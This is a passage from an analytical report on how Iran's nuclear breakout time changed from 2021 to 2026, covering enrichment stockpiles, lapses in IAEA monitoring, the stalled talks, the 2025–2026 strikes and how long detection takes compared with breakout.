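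Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran rearranged the six cascades there into three connected pairs and fed them uranium gas enriched to up to 5 percent.

Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute estimated that a plant delivering 6,000 SWU a year, which he thought was probably less than Iran had, could turn 20 percent gas into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about a month. Iran did not yet have enough of that gas. It would need roughly 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, and in May it had 62.8 kilograms (Metzler, 2021, *IAEA Says Iran Increasing Stockpile of Highly-Enriched Uranium*).

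On 11 April 2021 a power failure, which Iran called sabotage, damaged centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. Six days later the IAEA verified that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent in the nearby pilot plant, which Iran's leaders presented as their response to the attack. No other state without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to that level.

The damage at Natanz did not last. On 25 August inspectors found that all 30 IR-1 cascades allowed by the deal were installed and 29 were running. Six cascades of IR-2ms and two of IR-4s were also installed. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium had fallen by 800 kilograms since May, to 2,441 kilograms, because it had used uranium enriched to 2 percent to make uranium enriched to 5 percent. Headlines about the total were a poor guide to breakout time, because the stock enriched to 60 percent had grown from 2.4 to 10 kilograms over the same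 months.

### What the inspectors could no longer see

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures on 23 February 2021. Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants, but they could no longer visit daily on request. They also no longer had records of centrifuge parts, stored centrifuges or uranium ore concentrate.

The IAEA negotiated a stopgap two days before the deadline. Its cameras and other instruments would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the data, so that the agency could rebuild its continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material and equipment are, if the deal was restored. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed in June. That month, an incident that Iran attributed to sabotage occurred at a workshop in Karaj that made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran removed the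 four cameras there. When it showed them to inspectors in September, one had been destroyed, and its recording unit and data were missing.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) concludes that the agency will never be able to restore its record of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate.

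Published breakout estimates were still fairly reliable after this, because they depend on the enrichment plants, which inspectors continued to visit. By May 2025 the agency had verified all the 60 percent gas that Fordow had produced since starting production at that level in November 2022. But the danger of sneak-out became harder to judge, because nobody outside Iran knew how many rotors it had made since February 2021 or could rule out a store of them at a secret site.

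### The talks to revive the deal

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 promising to return to the deal if Iran resumed complying with it. Talks opened in Vienna in April, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran would not meet the Americans directly. The talks stopped in June, after Iran elected Ebrahim Raisi president, and resumed in late November.

By then Iran had 17.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and 113.8 kilograms enriched to 20 percent, according to Daily Sabah (2021). The separative-work formula shows that these two stocks were enough for a bomb without any low-enriched gas, with a little to spare. The remaining enrichment would have taken about 350 SWU, less than two weeks' work for the centrifuges in Iran's main plants that August.

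In February 2022 negotiators were still arguing over how to bring Iran's programme back within the limits and which American sanctions broke the agreement, according to Iran International's *US Officials*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Iran may also have argued that going back to its oldest centrifuges was impractical because attacks widely attributed to Israel had reportedly destroyed some of them. The State Department warned that Iran's advances would make a return to the agreement impossible within a few weeks.

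The talks stalled in March. Russia, newly under sanctions for invading Ukraine, demanded guarantees for its trade with Iran, and Iran wanted the United States to stop listing its Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation. In August the European Union proposed what it called a final text. Iran asked for firmer guarantees against another American withdrawal, and for the IAEA to close its investigation of the undeclared sites. Biden could not bind his successor, for the same reasons that had left the original deal vulnerable to withdrawal, and the Europeans would not give up the investigation. That autumn Iran's crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia made an agreement even harder politically, and the talks did not resume.

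### Why a restored deal would not have restored the year

American officials concluded in late 2021 that reviving the deal with its original limits on centrifuges and uranium would leave Iran with a breakout time of less than twelve months. They still thought it worth reviving. Iran could ship out or dilute its uranium and put its new centrifuges back into storage, but it would keep what it had learned from building and running them. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that restoring the deal could not make up for that knowledge, Iran International reported.

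A breakout estimate depends partly on which stored centrifuges Iran is assumed to bring back, and that assumption depends on its experience with them. The official twelve-month estimate in 2015 assumed that Iran would bring back only IR-1s in a dash. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official cited by the Congressional Research Service, wrote in October 2021 that without its recent experience Iran would probably have relied on less efficient centrifuges. The 2015 assumption became hard to defend after 2019, because Iran soon took IR-2ms out of storage and had six cascades of them at the main Natanz plant by August 2021.

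Albright and Burkhard's estimate of seven or eight months under the original deal already allowed for 1,000 reinstalled IR-2m centrifuges. If Iran could have 2,000 of them running after three months, the simple formula gives a little over six months. By this reckoning, part of the fall from a year came from an original estimate that was too long, and Iran's conduct had shown the critics of that estimate to be right. The rest was a real loss, since Iran now had more advanced centrifuges and more practice in installing them.

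Iran had also learned to rearrange its cascades. In 2021 it changed how it produced 60 percent enriched uranium several times within months, and at Fordow it installed new pipework that made one set of IR-6 centrifuges easier to switch between enrichment levels. Such practice shortens the set-up period at the start of a breakout.

Negotiators could have demanded that Iran destroy its advanced centrifuges instead of storing them. Iran would then have needed months to build replacements, but its engineers would still have known how to build them. Negotiators also could not have been sure of finding every centrifuge. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* mentions the agency's concern that the gap in monitoring would make some limits hard to verify under a restored deal.

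The officials' conclusion left open whether the deal was still worth having. Einhorn still thought six months would be enough, while some other former officials feared that anything shorter would leave Washington unable to respond. Iran was already within weeks of a bomb's worth of material, so even six months would have been a large gain.

### From one bomb's worth to ten

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium in May 2022 was 3,809.3 kilograms, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), and American officials said it could yield several weapons if Iran enriched it further. That November, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent at Fordow as well.

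On 21 January 2023 inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had connected two IR-6 cascades in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent (L'Orient Today, 2023). Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023) notes that inspectors saw no stock of uranium enriched to that level.

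Enrichment levels fluctuate, and samples from the first days of 60 percent production in April 2021 reached 63 percent. The jump to 83.7 percent was much larger, and Iran's failure to declare the change gave inspectors good reason to ask whether it was deliberate. But the particles were microscopic, and a plant trying to make bomb material would have had to collect it somewhere. Whether or not Iran intended it, the episode showed that those cascades could enrich uranium close to weapons-grade, which matters for a breakout estimate.

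In March 2023, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimated in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could break out in 12 days, using only three cascades of advanced centrifuges and half of its 60 percent enriched uranium. They warned that inspectors might not detect the breakout promptly.

The last and largest increase began on 5 December 2024, two weeks after another censure by the IAEA's board, when Iran started feeding two IR-6 cascades at Fordow with gas enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. By the formula, reaching 60 percent from 20 takes little more than a quarter of the work it takes from 5. With up to 350 centrifuges, Iran could make over 34 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a month, and about 42 kilograms is enough for one significant quantity. Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025)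 quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, reporting that the stock of 60 percent uranium had risen from 182 to 275 kilograms in three months. It was about 409 kilograms by 17 May 2025.

The last figure comes from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), issued that September. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. The estimate was partly an extrapolation from inspections up to the day before and the plants' past output. The Congressional Research Service gives the same number as the weight of the gas, but the IAEA counted only the uranium in it, and the gas would weigh about 650 kilograms. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the stock could be enough for as many as 10 bombs, which agrees with the formula.

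The table shows the whole sequence, with stocks in kilograms of uranium. The total for any date can include small amounts in solid form.

| Date | What happened | Enriched uranium | Published breakout estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Iran announces that it will stop observing some limits | Up to 202.8 allowed, at no more than 3.67% | About 12 months (US intelligence, January) |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds 300 kg of gas and 3.67% | August: 216.5 at up to 3.67%; about 25 at 4.5% | Half a month shorter (Albright and Stricker) |
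| November 2019 | Iran enriches at Fordow | 372.3, all below 5% | None given here |
| February 2020 | Iran has dropped all operational limits | 268.5 at up to 2%; 752.4 at up to 4.5% | 3.8 months (Albright and Burkhard) |
| January 2021 | Iran enriches to 20% at Fordow | November 2020: 2,442.9 at up to 4.5% | 3 to 6 months (Arms Control Association, August 2020) |
| February 2021 | Iran ends the wider inspections | May: 62.8 at 20%; 2.4 at 60% | About a month, given enough 20% gas (Henderson) |
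| April 2021 | Iran enriches to 60% at Natanz | August: 503.8 at up to 2%; 1,774.8 at up to 5%; 84.3 at 20%; 10.0 at 60% | None given here |
| June 2022 | Iran removes the deal's monitoring equipment | May: 3,809.3 in total | As little as one week (State Department, March) |
| January 2023 | Inspectors find particles at 83.7% | February: 3,760.8 in total | 12 days (Albright and colleagues) |
| December 2024 | Iran speeds up 60% production at Fordow | 182 at 60% before the change; 275 by the next quarterly report | Under two weeks for 5 to 6 bombs' worth (Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*) |
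| June 2025 | The last IAEA estimate before the war | 2,391.1 at up to 2%; 6,024.4 at up to 5%; 184.1 at 20%; 440.9 at 60% | "Probably less than one week" (Defense Intelligence Agency, May) |

### Which change mattered most

The separative-work formula can distinguish the effect of the uranium from that of the centrifuges. The next table starts from the deal's 11.6 months and changes one factor at a time. The calculations use 0.9 SWU a year for an IR-1, 3.6 for an IR-2m or IR-4, and 4.5 for an IR-6. They leave out set-up time and breakdowns.

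| Date | Iran's actual uranium, with the deal's machines | The deal's uranium, with Iran's actual machines | Both as they really were |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 4.4 months | 9.6 months | 3.7 months |
| August 2021 | 6 weeks | 5 months | Under 3 weeks |
| June 2025 | 10 days | 4 weeks | Under a day |

In the first year, breakout time fell mainly because Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew. Restarting Fordow's IR-1 centrifuges alone would have cut it by only two months. In 2021 the enrichment level mattered most. Iran's 94 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent shortened breakout time far more than its two tonnes enriched to below 5 percent. Better centrifuges also halved the remaining time.

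By June 2025 Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with over 20,000 centrifuges, and only 42 of those cascades were IR-1s. Running all of the cascades would have given roughly 60,000 SWU a year, thirteen times what the deal allowed. That capacity would have cut breakout to about a month even if Iran had kept its stockpile to 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas.

Nobody believes that Iran could have broken out in under a day, because when enrichment takes so little time, the estimate depends on how quickly operators can reconnect the cascades and bring them up to the right concentration. This helps to explain why official figures became hard to compare. In 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at one week. According to Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb* (2025), US Strategic Command said in 2025 that it had fallen from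 10–15 days to under one week. The difference between these figures is smaller than the uncertainty about set-up time. Meanwhile, Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium had grown many times over, which an estimate for one bomb does not reflect.

### Was Iran building a bomb or a bargaining position?

The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran was escalating to gain leverage. Iran told the IAEA about each breach in advance, took small, reversible steps, and promised to return to the limits if it got its sanctions relief. A government rushing to build a bomb would have no reason to do any of this. Several later steps followed an attack or a censure, which also supports the argument.

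The argument is weaker for the steps Iran took from 2021 onwards. Iran could give up its stock of 60 percent uranium in exchange for sanctions relief, but it could not give up its experience with centrifuges or restore the missing record of rotors. The steps it could not reverse made the deal less valuable to the Americans, whom Iran was trying to persuade.

In August 2021, Iran also made 200 grams of uranium metal enriched to 20 percent. It had told the IAEA that it wanted a new fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, but the fuel material it made from this batch turned out to be unsuitable. Two hundred grams is far too little for a weapon. However, a bomb's core is made of metal, and the work gave Iran practice in a skill that American analysts thought it lacked.

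Leverage and hedging would look much the same from outside, because either would lead a government to build up its capacity and stop short of making a weapon. Iran may also have wanted both, or changed its mind as the talks failed. If it wanted only leverage, the policy failed, because by June 2025 Iran had not won back the sanctions relief it received in 2016.

### Three years within reach

From early 2022 until the war of June 2025, Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium within days or weeks, but it did not. It also left a uranium metal production line at Isfahan idle, though the line had been ready since May 2021. In May 2025 inspectors verified that no nuclear material had ever entered it.

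US intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Grossi said later that as of June 2025 the IAEA had no information pointing to a systematic programme to build a weapon. The American assessments had become a little less reassuring, however, because later editions left out a statement from early 2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

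Iran had practical reasons to wait. Inspectors were still visiting its enrichment plants, so a dash for a bomb might have brought an attack before Iran had one. Even after enriching enough uranium, Iran would have needed months more, perhaps a year, to turn the uranium gas into a weapon. Khamenei may also have thought Iran gained more from being close to a bomb than from having one. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered most to him. Iran kept adding to its 60 percent uranium until the week the war began, and by then it had enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

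## What have the strikes since June 2025 done to Iran's breakout time?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants and put almost every known centrifuge out of action. That should have lengthened Iran's breakout time, which American defence intelligence had put at "probably less than one week" the month before. But the bombing also ended the inspections on which breakout estimates depend, and by December 2026 they had not resumed at any enrichment plant. Iran may well need longer to produce enough material for a bomb than it did before the strikes, but nobody outside the country can show how much longer.

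### From the Board's vote to the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at sites it had never declared. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons.

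On the same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day, and they have still not seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any uranium.

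The United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks ended on 24 June. The agency had stopped its inspections when the Israeli attacks began, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites.

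### Snapback and the end of the deal

By then France, Germany and the United Kingdom had started snapback by notifying the Security Council on 28 August. They had earlier offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its 60 percent uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The option to use snapback would lapse on 18 October. JINSA, a Washington group that favours close security ties with Israel, warned in its *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) that the Cairo agreement let Iran stall until Russia took over the Council's presidency on 1 October.

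On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to block it. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, also with four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by skipping steps in the dispute procedure. They say Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025, as scheduled. The Europeans and the United States hold that the six older Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to stop all enrichment, are back in force. The IAEA's Board took the same view when it asked Grossi in November 2025 to report on Iran's compliance with those resolutions.

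Under one reading, Iran may not enrich uranium at all, while the other lets it enrich as much as it likes, provided that inspectors can check the material. Neither reading keeps the deal's limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas or its cap on centrifuges.

The negotiators designed snapback to restore pressure while Iran was still months from a bomb's worth of material. The Europeans used it after Iran's plants had been bombed, to keep the sanctions from expiring permanently. They may have lost some inspections as a result, since Iran then called the Cairo agreement void. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another critical resolution. The loss was probably small, because an IAEA report of 12 November had found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

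### The war of 2026

On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, and asked to visit. Iran replied that the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not let the inspectors in. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and Grossi advised on how inspectors could verify an agreement.

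Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again. This time they concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, but satellite images also showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding that left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement. One method it included was dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes its collapse to the dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

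On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The referral put little new pressure on Iran, because UN sanctions were already back in force and Russia and China could veto any further measures.

In his next report, dated 13 November, Grossi expressed increasing concern about the Isfahan plant and again asked for access to the tunnels because of the traffic outside. When the Board met the following week, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency's only inspections that quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

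Bomb damage cannot be the only reason Iran kept inspectors out of its nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA, the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities untouched, including the research reactor in Tehran, but Iran had kept inspectors out of all of these except the three units at Bushehr. In a letter of 3 November, Iran argued that Trump's threats of further attacks had removed the conditions for normal safeguards.

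The talks have not recovered. In late October Vice President JD Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, proposing direct negotiations. On 12 November Trump announced that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Vance still met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December to coordinate messages to Iran. A US official told Axios that no serious talks were under way, and Trump did not plan to decide his next steps before the new year (reported in Arabic in Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*). Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions and end its naval blockade first.

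### "Obliterated", "years" and "months"

American officials gave very different accounts of the June 2025 strikes within two weeks. None of them rested on an inspection of the bombed plants. The Institute for Science and International Security published its own assessment that September, which Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) summarises. The main claims were these:

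| Who, and when | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, 21 June 2025 | Iran's main enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated" | None; he spoke within hours of the bombing |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked 24 June | The strikes had set Iran back by a few months | Early damage reports from the US military; the agency had low confidence in the result |
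| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA, 25 June | Several key plants were destroyed and would take years to rebuild | New intelligence from a source he called reliable but did not identify |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA, late June | Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months | The agency's knowledge of Iran's industry |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | The strikes had set Iran back by one to two years, probably nearer two | Unpublished assessments within the department |
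| Institute for Science and International Security, September | The strikes had disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants | IAEA reports |

Several of these claims can be true together. Ratcliffe described how long Iran would need to replace large plants, and Grossi how soon it could run a few cascades. Iran does not need a plant the size of Natanz to enrich 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth of material, so destroying Natanz matters less for breakout time than for the production of reactor fuel. Trump's word fits the visible damage at some sites but not Iran's nuclear programme as a whole, because the uranium probably survived. The Arms Control Association thought this likely in November 2025, and Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said in May 2026 that Iran still had all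 its nuclear material "as far as we know".

The Defense Intelligence Agency and Parnell contradict each other more directly, since both estimated how far the strikes had set Iran back. The Agency's figure was early and tentative, and Parnell spoke for the Pentagon, which had an interest in showing that its operation had worked. A later estimate supports the shorter delay.

### Nine months to a year from what?

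American intelligence still thought Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, according to a Reuters report of 4 May 2026 that other news outlets repeated. The Straits Times published it as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that before June 2025 the agencies thought Iran could probably produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. They and a third source said the estimate rose to that level after the June strikes. The war that began in February 2026 had not changed it.

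The estimate therefore covers both the material and a finished weapon. Iran International described the same assessment as the time needed "to accumulate sufficient material", which would make it a breakout time. Reuters' wording is more likely to be right. Breakout time alone was under a week before the strikes, so an estimate of three to six months for that period must have included work on the bomb itself.

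Comparing "less than a week" with "nine months to a year" would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the strikes. Measured on the same basis before and after, the strikes added about six months. That is closer to the leaked estimate of a few months than to Parnell's one to two years. The sources did not say how much of the added time came from lost centrifuges, the difficulty of retrieving uranium from tunnels, or damage to weapons work.

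Even the starting figure is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In 2022 a State Department official estimated that weaponisation alone would take about a year, twice the upper end of the agencies' 2025 range for the entire process of making a bomb. The agencies may have assumed a cruder bomb or thought that Iran had made progress on the design, but Reuters did not report their reasoning.

The estimate also counts from a decision to build a bomb, which is why it could stay the same for almost a year. The estimate does not mean that Iran would have a bomb by summer 2026 or that it had used up part of that time.

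### The missing inputs

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. It also had 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The IAEA now has no information about the size, composition or location of either stock. It believes about half the 60 percent uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels but cannot verify this.

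After losing continuity of knowledge, inspectors have to measure everything again, and the new measurements may not show where any missing material went. Suppose they returned and found 400 of the 441 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. The other 41 might be under rubble, have leaked from a damaged container, or be in a secret plant. About 42 kilograms is enough for a significant quantity, so a discrepancy of less than a tenth of the stock could be enough for a bomb.

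The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, since it lost its record of them in 2021 and Iran may have had uncounted machines in storage when the strikes began. Iran was also digging tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, for a plant that it said would assemble advanced centrifuges. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, the site was not visibly attacked in June 2025, could assemble several thousand centrifuges a year and might also have room for enrichment. The tunnels seemed nearly finished, but the plant was not yet operating. By September 2026 Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike the site (Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026)).

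The next table uses the separative-work formula to show how much these gaps matter. It gives the time to enrich one significant quantity with two hypothetical numbers of surviving IR-6 centrifuges, assuming 4.5 SWU a year each and tails of 0.3 percent. It excludes the time needed to build and start up a plant.

| Best uranium Iran can still use | Work for one significant quantity | With 175 IR-6s, about one cascade | With 1,000 IR-6s |
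|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 126 SWU | 2 months | 10 days |
| 20 percent | 513 SWU | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| 5 percent | 1,540 SWU | 2 years | 4 months |
| Natural uranium | 5,359 SWU | 7 years | 14 months |

Estimates of Iran's breakout time since the strikes range from ten days to seven years, and no public evidence rules out either figure. Iran might have no working centrifuges, in which case its breakout time would depend on how fast it could make some. It would need no further enrichment if it built a crude device directly from uranium enriched to 60 percent.

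The table also suggests why destroying centrifuges gained less time than one might expect from the number destroyed. The strikes disabled nearly 22,000 machines, but if Iran had a single cascade of 175 in a hidden plant and could reach its 60 percent uranium, it could finish enriching enough for a bomb in about two months.

The Institute for Science and International Security, which had published breakout estimates for more than 15 years, gave none in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). In a passage that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, it explained that an estimate would need "unsubstantiated speculation" about surviving centrifuges and uranium. This was the right decision because its method depends on the inspectors' counts. American intelligence agencies can still produce a figure from other sources, such as intercepted communications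 and informants, but outsiders cannot check it.

The distinction between breakout and sneak-out no longer means much in Iran. The known plants are damaged and uninspected, so any attempt to build a bomb would probably be secret from the start. Iran could take longer than in May 2025 to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to do so, but other countries could have less time to respond after detecting the effort.

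### Did force delay a bomb or make one more attractive?

Supporters of the strikes can also point to damage beyond the centrifuges. In May 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had severely set back Iran's ability to build the weapon itself by wrecking facilities and killing key people, as Vilches Arguello reports in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Albright told Reuters that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Engineers who have shaped uranium metal or tested detonators are harder to replace than their notes. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that destroying Iran's air defences also reduced the danger, because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites if it raced to build a bomb.

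If Albright is right, the strikes lengthened the time Iran needs for weaponisation, which breakout estimates don't include. This delay may be the most lasting damage, though its size is also uncertain. Rubio's argument depends on finding the site in time, which has become harder without inspectors.

Critics reply that the attacks gave Iran stronger reasons to want a bomb. Until June 2025 Iran had stopped short of building one and let inspectors into its enrichment plants, and it was attacked anyway. The attack in February 2026 came during negotiations. A government in that position might conclude that only a finished weapon would protect it, and some people in Iran have called for reconsidering the policy of not seeking one. Iraq set a precedent when Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed his reactor in 1981.

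Iranian leaders could also draw the opposite lesson. Israel had found and killed many of their scientists and knew where their plants were, so a new project might provoke another attack before it produced anything. The public evidence does not show which view has prevailed. The American estimate implies that if Iran had started in July 2025, it could have finished a bomb by mid-2026. No government has announced that it did, which is mild evidence that Iran did not start or that the work proved harder than expected.

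There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether force made Iran more willing to accept limits. In July 2026, during renewed American strikes, US intelligence analysts judged that Iran was unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Its stance on inspections had hardened too. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The 2025 attack did begin the day after the Board's finding, but Israel must have planned so large an operation long before the vote, so the finding cannot have prompted it.

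Iran's suspicion still makes inspections harder to restore. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested it could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to assure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off describes this problem well, because a state that expects to be bombed has reason to fear what inspectors learn about its surviving sites.

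The memorandum of June 2026 pointed to a way to lengthen breakout time without anyone knowing how many centrifuges Iran had left. If Iran diluted its 60 and 20 percent uranium to 5 percent, the enrichment work needed for a first bomb would rise about twelvefold, from 126 SWU to 1,540. Inspectors would first have to find and measure the uranium, but they could then watch the dilution. Trump abandoned the memorandum after three weeks. On 4 November he told reporters that he was "totally convinced" the bombing had been necessary and that he would do it again.

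## Is one year long enough to detect and stop a breakout?

A year of breakout time helps other governments only if they can use it. They have to notice the dash, agree on an answer and carry it out before the state has enough material for a bomb:

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

The right-hand side approximates the exact limit, which is the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the moment when others can no longer respond to it. The window is shorter than breakout time if the state can hide its material before it has enough for a weapon, and longer if outsiders can still find the unfinished weapon after that point. American negotiators treated the two as equal.

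Iran International, summarising a Wall Street Journal report in 2022, described breakout as the time Washington needs to detect an Iranian bomb programme and take counter-measures. That confuses how fast Iran can work with how fast others can react. The Arms Control Association kept the two apart in 2014, when it wanted a deal to increase the time Iran would need and reduce the time others would need to react.

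### How soon inspectors should notice

The standard safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to the "timely detection" of missing material, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes. In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA defined "timely" with three deadlines, which set how often inspectors had to visit any state that it had not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear work.

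| Material | Deadline for detecting a diversion | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | One month | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | Three months | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year | 3 to 12 months |

Every deadline equals or exceeds the longest time in the last column. A state that had finished all its other preparations could therefore complete the metal parts before inspectors were due to detect anything. The IAEA's 2022 edition kept the same conversion times but described a more flexible method, in which the agency plans inspections for each state by analysing the routes that state could take to a bomb.

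These general deadlines would have been nearly useless for the Iran deal. Iran was allowed to stockpile only low-enriched uranium, so the deadline for detecting its loss would have been a year, as long as the breakout time. The stockpile also held only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a tenth of the 75 kilograms in a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. The deal relied on its own monitoring, including daily access to the enrichment plants, which could expose a breakout attempt at a known plant within days.

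### From an alarm to a decision

A discrepancy in a plant's accounts does not prove that a state is cheating. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets the acceptable chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less. It sets the chance of catching a real diversion at 90 percent for a "high" level of assurance and 20 percent for a "low" one. Up to five in every 100 checks may therefore show a shortfall when nothing is missing, and real diversions are so rare that most alarms will be false. A government that bombed or imposed sanctions after the first alarm would usually be acting on a false one.

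A state can shorten the time left to respond by disguising the start of a breakout as a technical or transport problem. FPRI quoted Albright's prediction that Iran would begin by "feigning problems in the conversion plant or delays in transporting" its surplus uranium. While diplomats discussed the excuse, the centrifuges would keep adding to the stock. By the separative-work formula, each month of delay takes about a month off the remaining breakout time, because the centrifuges are doing work that the breakout would need anyway. FPRI therefore preferred a low limit on centrifuges, since Iran would have to install new machines to exceed it and could not pass that off as an accident.

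Some ambiguity is hard to avoid even with frequent inspections, as the dispute over the 83.7 percent particles at Fordow showed in 2023.

### Iraq's race, 1990 to 1991

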